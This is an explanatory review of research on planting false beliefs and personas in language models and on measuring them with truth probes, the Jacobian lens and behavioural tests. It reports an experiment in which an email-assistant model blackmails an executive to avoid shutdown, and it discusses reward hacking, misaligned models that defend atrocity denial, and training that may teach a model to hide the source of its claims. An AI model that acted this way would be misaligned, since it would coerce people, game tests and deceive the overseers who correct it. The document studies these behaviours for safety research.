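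Prompting and training on documents differed more clearly when the researchers challenged the false claim. In one test, the system prompt told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. The prompted model reported that Kansas voters had defeated the amendment, while the model trained on documents repeated that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%. Models trained on documents also mostly kept the false claim when they were asked to find the error in a text that repeated it, and when a second model argued against it over four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the claim in these tests.

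The cake claim shows how an implanted belief can coexist with the correct information. Slocum and colleagues trained the claim into Qwen3-32B, which can write out its reasoning before answering. In one transcript, the model acknowledged that 350°F is the common advice, then chose 450°F anyway. Across six implanted claims, allowing up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning made almost no difference, and the model changed which claim it supported partway through in at most about 10% of cases. The beliefs might have been deep, or current training might simply not teach models to question their assumptions.

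Even claims implanted by training were not fully robust, especially egregious ones. A model trained on inverse-cube gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The models also changed their answers more in response to evidence than to argument. When a simulated web search returned the true account, the trained models gave up many of their implanted claims. But for most classes of claim, a search that returned the false account had a comparable effect on the original model, so giving up a claim when an apparently authoritative source contradicts it is not a sign of shallow belief.

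### Standard truth probes rate prompted falsehoods as true

For the internal test, Slocum and colleagues trained a logistic probe on layer 35 of each altered 70B model. The training data were 200 true and false answers to multiple-choice questions that sorted companies, plants, artists and so on into categories. They then applied the probe to questions about the implanted claims, filling in the true answer once and the false answer once. For cakes, these would be 350°F and 450°F. If p is the probe's score between 0 and 1, an implant succeeds on a question only when both verdicts reverse:

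p(false answer) > ½ and p(true answer) < ½

The implanted belief rate is the share of questions on which this happens. It was high for most claims outside the egregious class, after both prompting and training on documents. By this measure, a prompted model represented the false answer as true and the true answer as false, even though it dropped the claim when told to reconsider.

One explanation is that the probe correctly measured the model's state at the time of the reading. The prompt may have changed that state temporarily while the weights kept the original fact. When Slocum and colleagues added the instruction to scrutinise its beliefs, the probe's reading fell further in prompted models than in trained ones, which supports this explanation. With that instruction, the probe's readings and the models' answers changed in the same direction.

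Alternatively, the probe may have followed the expected answer, as in Jayabahu's game, and a system prompt asserting 450°F changes that answer. Slocum and colleagues also tried the probe on ordinary chat answers, where the implants looked less successful. But there it rated many of the falsehoods as true even in the unaltered model, so that comparison is weak evidence. Either way, a standard truth probe does not show whether a claim comes from the prompt or from the weights. The same problem arises when researchers apply these tests to personas, and when a long conversation shifts a probe's output without any training.

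### Adversarial probes

A standard truth probe is trained on unrelated facts and then tested on the implanted claim. Slocum and colleagues designed a stricter test, adversarial probing, in which the probe's training data include implanted falsehoods labelled as false. The probe could then find a single direction that separates implanted falsehoods from genuine knowledge, if one exists.

They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in Llama 3.1 8B, and also used 20 ordinary facts that they did not implant. For each of these 60 subjects, they had true and false statements. They trained a probe at layer 15 on 59 subjects and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for every subject. If a probe rates inverse-cube gravity as false without being trained on the gravity statements, it must rely on something that other implanted falsehoods share.

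Because the 20 true implants were also taught through synthetic documents, the probe can't simply detect recent training on such documents and label every claim learned that way false. When Slocum and colleagues removed the true implants, the probe detected more of the false claims about events before the cutoff, so some of the detectable difference does come from the training process.

With the true implants in place, the probe detected most of the falsehoods. It missed only trained-in claims from the two most plausible classes: all of those about events after the cutoff, and three of the five about events before it. It missed none in the cake claim's class. The misses on events after the cutoff are not very surprising, since the model had no stored account for the implant to contradict. The failures also come from linear probes on one layer of a fairly small model, so a different method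 might still find a difference.

Slocum and colleagues warn that "distinguishability does not necessarily imply disbelief". They examined an adversarial probe with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features that people can often interpret. Some of the features the probe relied on responded to false statements and conspiracy theories, but others responded to hypothetical scenarios or to whether something was normal or unusual. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise far more often than ordinary web pages do, so the probe may have partly learned to recognise claims that the documents had presented as surprising. Recognising such claims would not show that the model disbelieved them, just as a person can remember that a fact was surprising and still believe it.

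Other work suggests that such traces are common. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that training on a narrow subject biases a model's activations strongly enough for simple tools to reveal the subject. Slocum and colleagues saw the same effect when they trained a small model on synthetic documents without the tag or the added web pages. On web text unrelated to the implanted claim, the average difference between the trained model's activations and the original model's pointed to words related to that claim. Such a difference is evidence that training covered the subject, but an auditor needs other tests to determine whether the model accepts what it learned.

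### Training a model to pretend

Training on synthetic documents can implant a false belief even when the model can tell that the documents are fake. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every document stating that it was fake and meant to instil a false belief. In another version they also listed what was false. When asked, the models easily recognised such documents as untrustworthy, but the notices weakened only the egregious claims. Training implanted the more plausible ones about as well as before.

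When the researchers instead trained the model on conversations in which the system prompt called the claim false and told the model to pretend it was true, the model no longer expressed the belief once they removed that prompt. This held for every class of claim. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the training changed a part of the model's processing that handles role-play and left its ordinary truth-telling alone, but they did not locate such a part in the activations. A simpler description is that the model learned to make the claim only when told to pretend. On both accounts, the training changed the weights without changing the ordinary assistant's beliefs.

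A model that is pretending to believe a falsehood can also answer differently from one that believes it. Slocum and colleagues gave models situations in which repeating the falsehood would cause real harm. This is a useful check because it gives a pretending model a reason to stop. A model that was told to pretend, but not trained on the documents, dropped subtle claims and claims about events before the cutoff much more often than the document-trained model did.

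### One model for any fact placed in a tag

Synthetic document finetuning requires a separate training run for each set of claims. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train one model that would accept any claim placed inside a tag in its system prompt. Their method, prompt-conditioned implantation, puts the claim in the prompt and the disposition to accept such claims in the weights, combining two features that the earlier experiments had kept separate.

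Each training example contains a false claim in the tag, followed by a document that treats the claim as true, and the model learns to predict only the document. Sutradhar and Roger added some examples with true claims so that the model would not learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood. They also added ordinary requests with an empty tag, an irrelevant tag or no tag, so that the model would otherwise behave normally. They tested the model on claims that had not appeared in training. Their belief rate counts an answer only if the model acts on the claim and never cites the tag or the prompt as its source, even in its written reasoning. An unaltered model often goes along with a tagged claim, but it usually mentions where the claim came from.

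On simple questions, the belief rate of Qwen3-8B rose from 0.09 without training to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. Between 100 and 10,000 facts, each tenfold increase added about 0.1. The test claims came from the same generator as the training claims, which probably made the task easier. On false claims from two public datasets, the rate rose from about 0.16 after 100 facts to about 0.6 after 4,000. The training may also work less well on larger models. After it, a 27-billion-parameter model acted on the claims about 90% of the time but did so without citing the prompt at most 20% of the time, so most of its apparent belief was open compliance with the tag.

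The implants were also weaker under pressure than those from a separate training run for each claim. Sutradhar and Roger had a user raise two short objections that offered no specific evidence, first asking the model whether it was sure and then insisting that authoritative references stated the opposite. Across 80 claims, the original model kept to the false claim in 0.6% of conversations and the prompt-conditioned model in 47%.

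The new method did less to impair the model's ability to tell real things from invented ones. Models trained on a single false claim gave invented things, such as a mineral called orrenite, an average probability of 0.34 of being real, compared with 0.12 for the prompt-conditioned model and less than 0.01 for the original model. Training a model on one falsehood can therefore make it more likely to rate other invented things as real, even when the documents never mention them.

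### How the Jacobian lens works

A model could learn to repeat a claim while still representing it as false, so Sutradhar and Roger also looked for signs of doubt in its activations. They used the Jacobian lens, a method for finding words that a model is disposed to say but may not have said. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the lens, which requires no labelled true and false statements.

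Take the residual stream at layer ℓ and token t, written h_ℓ,t. A small change to it passes through the remaining layers and alters the final-layer activation at that token and at later ones, t′. For small changes, the effect is approximately linear:

Δh_final,t′ ≈ (∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t) Δh_ℓ,t

The matrix in brackets is the Jacobian. In any one text, it mixes the general effect of an activation with the use that this particular text makes of it. Gurnee and colleagues therefore average it over tokens and over 1,000 varied prompts to obtain one matrix for each layer:

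J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over t, t′ ≥ t and the prompts

To read an activation, they multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's usual last step, which turns a final-layer activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here norm rescales the activation, W_U converts it into scores, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The top-ranked tokens are those the activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later, on average across contexts.

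An older method, the logit lens, leaves out the Jacobian J_ℓ, so it decodes every layer as if it used the final layer's coordinates. Suppose activations had only two numbers, and the final layer used the first for "Paris" and the second for "false", and a middle layer did the reverse. A middle-layer activation of (3, 0) would stand for "false", but the logit lens would decode it as "Paris". The Jacobian would swap the numbers to (0, 3), which decodes correctly as "false".

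The basic lens can only find concepts that correspond to a single token. Its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and in the last few it mainly shows the next word, so Sutradhar and Roger averaged their results over layers 16 to 28 of the 36 in Qwen3-8B. At each position, they counted how many of the top ten tokens were on a list of English and Chinese words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken".

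Just after the original model read a false claim in the tag, the count averaged 0.534, or about one such word in every two lists. After a true claim, it averaged 0.007. In the prompt-conditioned model, the counts were 0.013 for false claims and 0.010 for true ones. In models each trained on a single claim, the count was 0.006 for their own claim but 0.324 for claims implanted in other models, so training on one claim did not entirely remove the signal. These counts were all taken before the model wrote anything, so the wording of its answer cannot explain them.

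A low count is still ambiguous, since it could mean that the model represents the claim as true or that training has suppressed doubt about anything in the tag. Sutradhar and Roger tested this with the simple false statements that Marks and Tegmark had used for their probes. When these statements appeared in the system prompt without the tag, the count was 1.74 in the original model and 0.31 to 0.34 in the trained ones. Training had therefore reduced the signal for false statements in system prompts generally, and the tag reduced it almost to zero. Fitting a new lens to each trained model gave the same results, so the original lens had probably not stopped working.

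The count also did not predict which implanted claims would last. In the prompt-conditioned model, its rank correlation with how often a claim survived the two objections was 0.03. The lens results make it less likely that the model internally rejected every claim it repeated, but they do not measure belief depth for individual claims.

### Training against a belief measure

After the document training, the models still sometimes wrote that "the provided facts" supported their answer. Sutradhar and Roger tried to remove this with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded responses more likely. A judge rewarded the model when it acted on the claim and never named the tag or the prompt as its source. This training raised the belief rate on most tests, in some cases to about the level reached with a separate training run for each claim.

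The reward was almost the same as the definition of the belief rate. As Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge, the model may have learned to stop mentioning the tag without changing how it treats the claim. Testing on new claims and different kinds of question does not remove the problem, because the habit of not mentioning the tag can generalise too. In one unsuccessful run, the belief rate reached 1.0 after the model's written reasoning had shrunk to almost nothing, so that score is very weak evidence of belief.

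This is why it is useful to have a measure that was not part of the reward. The falsity count stayed low after reinforcement learning, and survival under objections rose from 47% to 55%. Within the retrained model, claims with higher falsity counts survived less often (correlation −0.37). These results give some support to the idea that the implants did more than make the model silent about their source, but the gain in survival was small compared with what the document training had already achieved.

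### From accepting a claim to acting on it

Slocum and colleagues tested isolated facts, but note that many uses in AI safety would involve larger systems of belief or beliefs about what is right. Sutradhar and Roger ran a small experiment with goals. In a fictional office, a 27-billion-parameter model acting as an email assistant could blackmail the executive who was about to shut it down. An instruction to put results before ethics raised the number of blackmail attempts from 11 to 23 in 60 runs. When the tag stated the same goal as a fact about the assistant, there were 14 attempts. Sutradhar and Roger do not claim that the model believed the tag's description of its situation, so the experiment cannot show whether a believed goal would have guided its behaviour.

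In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested an implanted belief closer to a value. They studied reward hacking, in which a model earns its training reward by exploiting a flaw, for example by making a program exit before any tests run. Learning to do this can cause emergent misalignment, but a system prompt during training that describes the hacking as acceptable can prevent it. Jose and Stastny asked whether about 56,000 synthetic documents with the same message could replace the prompt.

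The documents appeared to work, in that Llama 3.3 70B described reward hacking favourably, applied that view in related contexts, defended it in debate and approved of its own hacks. But after reinforcement learning had taught it to hack, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had never seen the documents. Passing the behavioural tests did not predict the belief's effect on later training, which was the opposite of what was intended.

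Jose and Stastny think the documents strengthened an existing association between reward hacking and bad behaviour instead of replacing it. In a comparison experiment, documents that linked hacking to particular ethical stances led the resulting hackers to adopt those stances, so the method could create a new association. Their depth tests were all behavioural, which leaves open whether an internal measure would have revealed the older association before training brought it out.

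## Five ways of giving a model a persona, compared with truth probes

Sturgeon and colleagues studied personas by using truth probes and behavioural tests on the same models. They gave models a character in four ways: a system prompt, examples in the context, fine-tuning, and Open Character Training. They compared these with emergent misalignment, which changes a model's behaviour without anyone writing a character for it. For each intervention, they measured how far a set of falsehoods moved towards "true" on the probe and whether the model stood by those falsehoods when a user objected.

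### Historical characters and matched falsehoods

The main results cover 15 historical characters because nobody really knows what a fictional villain such as Voldemort believes about the physical world. The errors of a past era are easier to establish, and a modern model has reliably learned that they are errors. The characters include famous people, such as Darwin, Marie Curie, Thucydides, Machiavelli, Alan Turing and Richard Nixon, and types, such as a 1930s radio engineer and a Victorian spiritualist.

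For each character, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 120 statements of each of four kinds. These are examples for Darwin:

| | Darwin would accept it | Darwin would reject it |
|---|---|---|
| False today | Era-believed: the luminiferous aether transmits light | Era-false: the Sun orbits the Earth |
| True today | Era-true: species evolve by natural selection | Era-disbelieved: the continents drift across the Earth |

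The main contrast is between the era-believed statements and the matched falsehoods, or era-false statements. If a persona changes only the wording of answers, a truth probe should treat both alike. About half of the era-believed statements come from the character's own field, and the rest are general misconceptions of the period, so Darwin's set includes physics he never studied.

Most of the results come from Llama 3.3 70B, with a replication on Qwen 3 8B. The work on emergent misalignment also uses Qwen 2.5 14B.

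### The five interventions

The system prompt is the one described earlier for Darwin, with the character's name, period, manner and limits of knowledge.

The in-context method starts the conversation with up to 32 questions and answers about a character's life, each harmless on its own, and never states who the character is. It comes from *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, a February 2026 post by Benji Berczi, Kyuhee Kim and colleagues, who found that Llama 3.3 70B began to identify as Hitler after about six such facts. They think the resulting personas are largely role-play, because the models infer that the user wants a character and then which one.

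For persona fine-tuning, Sturgeon and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 answer 300 questions in character, then trained a separate model on each character's answers. Many of the questions have nothing to do with science. For example, when asked about a smell that brings back a place, the Darwin character recalls the damp vegetation of the Brazilian forests. The training data therefore mostly convey the characters' voices and biographies and contain little Victorian physics.

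Open Character Training goes further. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, developed it as a public counterpart to the methods that AI companies use to shape their assistants. It starts from a "constitution", a list of about ten first-person statements describing the character. A teacher model reads the constitution and answers a set of prompts in character, while the student model answers the same prompts in its ordinary voice. The student then learns to prefer the teacher's answers through direct preference optimisation, whose basic loss for one pair of answers is

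loss = −log σ(β(log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))))

Here y⁺ is the teacher's answer, y⁻ is the student's ordinary answer, π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and π₀ is the probability under the starting model. Maiya and colleagues set the constant β to 0.1. The loss falls when the in-character answer gains probability relative to the ordinary one, so the method pushes the model away from its default assistant replies as well as towards the character. Simple fine-tuning on a character's answers has no term that pushes the model away from those replies.

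In the last stage, the student writes its own training data. It produces 10,000 reflections on its character (such as a long encyclopedia-style biography of itself) and 2,000 conversations between two copies of the persona. Training on these texts teaches the model that the assistant has this character, including details the constitution never mentioned. Maiya and colleagues tested the method on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, using 11 characters, including sarcastic, loving and malicious ones. Sturgeon and colleagues applied it to their historical figures on Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B.

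Training on bad medical advice produced the models with emergent misalignment. Before this training, none of their answers to a standard set of questions were misaligned. Afterwards, 6% of Llama 3.3 70B's answers were, along with 10% of Qwen 3 8B's and 12.6% of Qwen 2.5 14B's. These models have no historical era, so Sturgeon and colleagues tested them on 13 categories of paired true and false statements. Two categories are atrocity denial and praise for the people who ordered atrocities. Others cover conspiracy theories, crime, betrayal and AI dominating humans, and some are controls, such as the capitals of countries.

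We can learn little about role-play from a probe reading if the model never took on the role. Claude Opus 4.6 judged that Llama spoke as the character in 100% of its answers with a system prompt and 98% after fine-tuning. But the answers scored only 59 out of 100 for how well they fitted the character's worldview with the system prompt, compared with 87 after fine-tuning. With 32 examples in context, the model adopted the identity just half the time on average, with rates of 80 to 100% for famous characters and zero for some obscure ones.

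### Standing by a falsehood

The behavioural tests follow Slocum and colleagues. After the model makes a claim, the user asks whether it is sure and adds that many experts disagree. Another model classifies the reply as a defence, a retraction, a hedge or incoherent, and only an outright defence counts. In a separate test, the user asks a follow-up question whose answer should depend on whether the claim is true.

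The model fine-tuned as Darwin backed down from its claim about the aether after one objection, saying it was no physicist and should not have spoken with such certainty. A model with emergent misalignment claimed that Pol Pot's evacuation of Cambodia's cities was a reasonable logistical decision. When challenged, it conceded that the user might see it differently, then repeated the claim almost word for word.

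| Intervention | Model | Lift towards "true" | Defended under challenge | Consistent downstream reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | Llama 3.3 70B | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| | Qwen 3 8B | +0.04 | 17% | 26% |
| Open Character Training | Llama 3.3 70B | +0.124 | 62% | 70% |
| | Qwen 3 8B | +0.089 | 42% | 54% |
| Emergent misalignment | Llama 3.3 70B | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |
| | Qwen 3 8B | +0.15 | 43% | 66–79% (separate training runs) |

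The fine-tuned Llama characters defended a statement 65% of the time when it was true both then and now, 14% of the time when it was false but people of the era believed it, and almost never when it was considered false in that era. Their voice was the same in all three cases. The underlying model's knowledge seems to affect how firmly a character speaks, even when the character has no reason to doubt the claim.

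Another explanation for some of the retractions is that the model was playing the role well. The description of Darwin calls him modest and willing to acknowledge uncertainty, and many of his era-believed statements lie outside his field, so a model might back down about the aether because Darwin would. Sturgeon and colleagues observed that models often retracted while remaining in character, which fits either explanation.

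High defence rates can overstate belief. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* argues that current measures cannot distinguish a model that believes a claim from one that is role-playing the belief. A character-trained Darwin that defends the aether 62% of the time may just be role-playing more persistently. The post suggests testing harmful beliefs, because a model might refuse to role-play them. By that standard, the misaligned models' claims about atrocities are better evidence of belief than Darwin's defence of the aether. But training on harmful advice could also have made those models more willing to role-play harmful beliefs, which would make the test less useful.

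A person who held Darwin's views would doubt continental drift as well as accept the aether. Character training, unlike the lighter methods, affected how models treated truths that such a person would reject. On Llama, the character-trained models denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model, and on a retrained probe, the scores of truths the era rejected fell by 0.146 relative to those of truths it accepted. Prompting, in-context examples and persona fine-tuning produced no significant drop of this kind. The probe result is fragile, because it did not appear with the frozen probe and the rejected truths do not match the accepted ones by topic. The rise in denials is large enough to take seriously, but a thorough performance would also produce it.

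Character training had a weaker effect on Qwen. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) found a similar difference on another trait. The best constitution raised Gemma-4-31B's scores on three sets of test cases from near the bottom of the scale to near its teacher's level, but on one of those sets no constitution raised Qwen3.5-9B's score far above its starting point. In both comparisons the Qwen model was smaller, which could explain the weaker effect, but it also came from a different family.

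### The lifts measure different things

The values in the lift column don't all measure the same thing. For persona fine-tuning, 0.05 is how far the era-believed statements themselves moved. For Open Character Training on Llama, 0.124 is how much further those statements moved than the matched era-false ones at layer 30. At layer 56, that difference is 0.201. For emergent misalignment, 0.28 is how far the two atrocity categories themselves moved at layer 56.

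Subtracting the change in the controls makes these figures more comparable. In the misaligned Llama model, the ordinary factual controls rose by 0.01, so the atrocity claims moved about 0.27 further than the controls. The gap between this and character training's 0.20 is smaller than in the table. Persona fine-tuning remains close to zero when measured in the same way as character training. The three interventions stay in the same order, but character training is closer to emergent misalignment than to simple fine-tuning, at least on the larger model and with a retrained probe.

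A more serious problem is that the interventions were tested on different falsehoods. After persona fine-tuning, Llama's era-believed statements had a calibrated score of 0.43, compared with 0.86 for era-true ones. The lift was only 0.05, so the era-believed statements must have started at about 0.38, already well above the average falsehood. Serious scientists once defended these claims, and their arguments are in the training data. The claim that Auschwitz was only a labour camp has a very different history there. Scoring the atrocity claims in the Darwin models and the aether claims in the misaligned ones could show whether the training or the choice of statements made the difference.

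The choice of statements matters, because the increases varied across the 13 categories. On Llama, atrocity denial rose by 0.29, praise for figures such as Hitler and Stalin by 0.27, conspiracy theories by 0.16, claims favouring AI dominance by 0.12, and endorsements of violence by only 0.03. If Sturgeon and colleagues had chosen violence as the headline category, emergent misalignment would have looked no deeper than persona fine-tuning. The increases don't divide neatly between facts and values, since praise for such figures is a value judgement and rose almost as much as the denial of documented events.

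The same two categories rose most in all three model families, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Training on a different dataset, insecure code, had a similar effect in Qwen 2.5 14B. Atrocity denial rose by 0.23, although only 1.3% of the model's answers were misaligned. However, claims favouring AI dominance fell by 0.36 and claims favouring betrayal fell by 0.31, so the model had not developed a general tendency to represent harmful statements as true.

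On average, none of the interventions moved false statements all the way into the region of true ones. The fine-tuned characters' false beliefs stayed below the midpoint. Among the misaligned models in the main comparison, the largest rise in any category was 0.41, for atrocity denial on Qwen 2.5 14B. A Llama model trained on three harmful datasets gave misaligned answers 38% of the time and reached 0.51 on the atrocity categories, but its control statements rose too. Individual statements may have crossed over, but it would overstate any of these results to say that the model now believes the falsehoods.

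### How the protection gap can be large when the lift is small

Sturgeon and colleagues compare prompting and in-context examples with the other methods using a second quantity, the protection gap. If Δ is the change in a group's average probe score after an intervention, then

protection gap = Δ(era-believed) − Δ(era-false)

At layer 56 of Llama 3.3 70B, the gap was 0.86 for the system prompt, 0.46 for 32 in-context examples, 0.93 for persona fine-tuning and 0.56 for Open Character Training. It was positive for every character under the first three methods and for 14 of the 15 under Open Character Training. These gaps look far larger than a lift of 0.05.

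Part of the reason is that a gap can open without any scores moving towards "true". At layer 30, persona fine-tuning changed the average score of era-believed statements by −0.07 and that of the matched era-false statements by −1.67, which gives a gap of 1.60. Scores fell for every category under every lighter method, including plain truths unrelated to the character, which dropped by 2.55 points after fine-tuning. "Protection" is a fair name for this, provided it isn't taken to mean that the protected statements' scores rose.

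The units also differ. Protection gaps are in raw probe points, whereas lifts are fractions of the distance between the average falsehood and the average truth. For character training at layer 56, the frozen probe gives a gap of 0.56 raw points and 0.04 on the calibrated scale. If both numbers describe the same shift, the average truth and the average falsehood are about 14 raw points apart:

0.56 / 0.04 = 14

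A gap of 0.93 is then about 0.07 of that distance. For Qwen, Sturgeon and colleagues report the gaps directly on the calibrated scale: 0.033 for both prompting and in-context examples, 0.050 for character training and 0.089 for persona fine-tuning. The effect is consistent across characters but small in absolute terms.

It is unclear why all the scores fall, though the format of the conversation probably accounts for some of the drop, and the character's style may too. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) scored how deeply persona prompts altered internal representations across 14 models, and found a deeper effect for a Shakespearean actor (0.61) than for a kindergarten teacher (0.36), whose manner is closer to an assistant's. But a shift caused purely by format or style should affect all true statements about equally. With 32 in-context examples, plain truths unrelated to the character fell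 by 3.26 points at layer 30, while modern truths fell by only 1.32. This difference of 1.94 points is about twice the protection gap for the same method and layer (0.88). Scores can therefore fall unequally among statements of the same truth value, so the case for a persona effect depends on how well the era-believed and era-false statements are matched.

The controls support the same conclusion. Neutral encyclopedia facts produced more than a third of the in-context gap on Llama. When Sturgeon and colleagues gave the model biographical facts taken at random from the other 14 characters, the gap was 0.67, only 0.21 smaller than with the right character's facts. A mixture of details from the lives of Herodotus, Tesla and Nixon was enough to make the model favour old beliefs over other falsehoods, which looks more like a general expectation of historical text than one person's worldview. On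 Qwen, only the matching facts produced a gap, though results for individual characters ranged from −1.55 to +4.03.

The size of the gap is not a reliable basis for ranking the methods. Sturgeon and colleagues tested the fine-tuned models with the training system prompt still in place, so at layer 56 fine-tuning added only 0.07 to the gap produced by a similar prompt alone. The order is different in an earlier anonymous release of the study's data, *When Roleplaying, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026). There, at layer 20 of Qwen 3 8B, the gap was 2.56 raw points for in-context examples, 2.07 for a system prompt and 0.55 for fine-tuning. The evidence that a gap exists is much more consistent across layers than the evidence about which method produces the largest one.

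### Whether the probe predicts what the model defends

If the probe measures something like belief, a fine-tuned character should defend higher-scoring falsehoods more often. Sturgeon and colleagues tested this with 1,800 era-believed statements, 120 for each character. Within a character, the correlation between a statement's score and whether the model defended it averaged 0.21, and it was positive for 14 of the 15 characters. The models defended about 7% of statements one standard deviation below the average score and 27% of those one standard deviation above it. Each standard deviation increase in score multiplied the odds of a defence by 2.2.

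A correlation of 0.21 accounts for about 4% of the variation, so a single statement's score is a poor guide to what the model will do with it. Plausibility is also a confounder, because some old errors are more plausible than others and would score higher on both measures. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore replaced each score with the amount it changed during training, and the correlation fell to 0.15. This is better evidence than the first correlation, because fine-tuning the model does not change a statement's plausibility. Both analyses use layer 30, where the probe did no better than chance on ordinary true and false statements in chat format, so it isn't clear which property the scores track.

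The within-category correlation between lift and consistent reasoning disappears in the misaligned models (−0.05). Sturgeon and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variation, since those models reasoned consistently from 82% of their claims regardless of lift.

The results by category suggest another reading, that the misaligned models were at least partly being stubborn. They defended false claims at high rates in every category, including the factual controls, where the probe's readings had hardly changed. Stubbornness would explain why a model insists on a false statement about a capital city while its activations still mark the statement as false. The 56% defence rate probably includes these controls, because the 390 challenges behind it divide evenly into 30 for each of the 13 categories.

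Sturgeon and colleagues checked whether the misaligned models would defend any claim at all. When they had Llama state ordinary truths and then challenged it, the misaligned version defended 35% of them, compared with 56% of the falsehoods. The original model defended truths more readily than falsehoods. The misaligned models therefore favour false claims, but favouring false claims in general is different from having absorbed a particular view of history. The probe singles out the atrocity claims, but the behavioural tests do not independently confirm that result.

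### Training budget and the rotated direction

Sturgeon and colleagues fine-tuned Llama and Qwen on answers in the voice of Ada Lovelace, using the same number of examples and the same settings as for the bad medical advice. They did this to check whether emergent misalignment looks deeper only because the misaligned models had more training.

| Examples | Model | Lift: Lovelace / misaligned | Defended: Lovelace / misaligned | Consistent: Lovelace / misaligned |
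|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 / +0.18 | 2% / 49% | 32% / 90% |
| 7,049 | Llama 3.3 70B | +0.17 / +0.44 | 3% / 46% | 26% / 91% |
| 4,000 | Qwen 3 8B | +0.07 / +0.03 | 10% / 41% | 32% / 66% |
| 7,049 | Qwen 3 8B | −0.05 / +0.29 | 10% / 33% | 21% / 79% |

The behavioural difference is large in every row, so the amount of training does not explain it. The probe results are noisier. With 4,000 examples there was no clear difference on Qwen. With 7,049 examples, the Lovelace version of Llama had a lift of 0.17, more than three times the headline figure for persona fine-tuning. The misaligned version reached 0.44 here but 0.28 in the main comparison, with the same model and number of examples, so differences of about 0.1 between interventions deserve little weight. The control also covers only one character and simple fine-tuning, so it does not show how Open Character Training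 would compare with the same amount of training.

Sturgeon and colleagues treat the rotation of the truth direction as further evidence that emergent misalignment is different in kind. At layer 56, the cosine with the original direction was 0.58 for emergent misalignment and 0.82 for persona fine-tuning. But it averaged only 0.40 for Open Character Training, a larger rotation than for emergent misalignment.

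Character training rotated the direction further than emergent misalignment did but produced a smaller lift, so the amount of rotation cannot measure how far a model's worldview has changed. A change in style can also rotate the direction, and character training changes style more thoroughly than training on a set of medical answers does. The rotation justifies checking results with more than one probe, but little else.

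For emergent misalignment, such a check supports the main result. With the original model's probe and calibration, the lift for atrocity denial on Llama was 0.48 instead of 0.29, and it was also larger on both Qwen models. Retraining the probe therefore did not cause the shift. But the lift measured with a frozen calibration includes any general rise in scores, so the larger figure is not necessarily more accurate.

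Changing probes shifts the raw scores even where the probe direction barely changes. Across 30 characters at layer 30, fine-tuning lowered the average raw score by 0.32, and switching from the original probe to a retrained one lowered it by 0.40. The two probes ranked Darwin's statements almost identically, so comparing scores between statements is safer than interpreting their absolute level.

### A system prompt that seems as deep as fine-tuning

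Sturgeon and colleagues' evidence suggests that a system prompt gives a model a convincing character with little underlying change. Another study from the same month seems to show prompts having a much larger effect. Berczi, Kim and colleagues built *Personascope*, a set of 30 behavioural tests that yields two scores from 0 to 1. The first is persona-adoption depth, which covers whether the model identifies as the character and keeps doing so when a user tells it to step out of the role. The second is value drift, which mostly measures how much more willing the model becomes to help with harmful requests or give misaligned answers. They took no internal measurements.

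They turned GPT-4.1 into Voldemort in several ways:

| Method | Depth of identity | Value drift |
|---|---|---|
| 32 examples in context | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuning that takes effect only with a tag in the prompt | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| Two-sentence system prompt | 0.99 | 0.64 |

All four versions introduced themselves as Voldemort. When a user asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, the in-context version refused, the fine-tuned one suggested finding compromising material, and the prompted one recommended turning the public against them. The depth scores changed little when a second model did the judging or when the researchers reworded the prompt. Llama 3.3 70B also took on the character from a prompt, with a depth of 0.96. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not, with a depth of 0.35, so the finding applies to permissive models.

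In both studies, a model could take on a persona in more than name without its values drifting. A prompted Marie Curie persona was deep and showed no drift. A persona called Spiral, which GPT-4o can adopt after a short seed text, had a depth of 0.81 and still refused all 40 harmful requests. Value drift only counts movement towards harm, though, so a Curie persona that had come to value scientific truth above a user's comfort would also score zero.

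Drift depended heavily on the prompt's wording. "You are Lord Voldemort", with no instruction to answer in character, gave a depth of 0.85 but a drift of only 0.18, compared with 0.64 for the full prompt, which included that instruction. A model that follows the instruction may be doing what it was told without valuing anything differently. The full prompt also produced more drift than ordinary fine-tuning while leaving every weight unchanged, so a large shift in behaviour on questions of value is not evidence of a stored change in values.

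The two studies mostly don't conflict, because they use "depth" to mean different things. Sturgeon and colleagues also found that a system prompt made the model fully adopt the character's identity. Their fine-tuned Darwin gives up the aether but keeps speaking as Darwin, so it would do well on a test of identity and badly on a test of belief. An instruction to stay in character is enough to explain a high identity score, even if what the model represents as true hasn't changed. Nobody ran a truth probe on the prompted Voldemort, so we don't know whether its activations changed.

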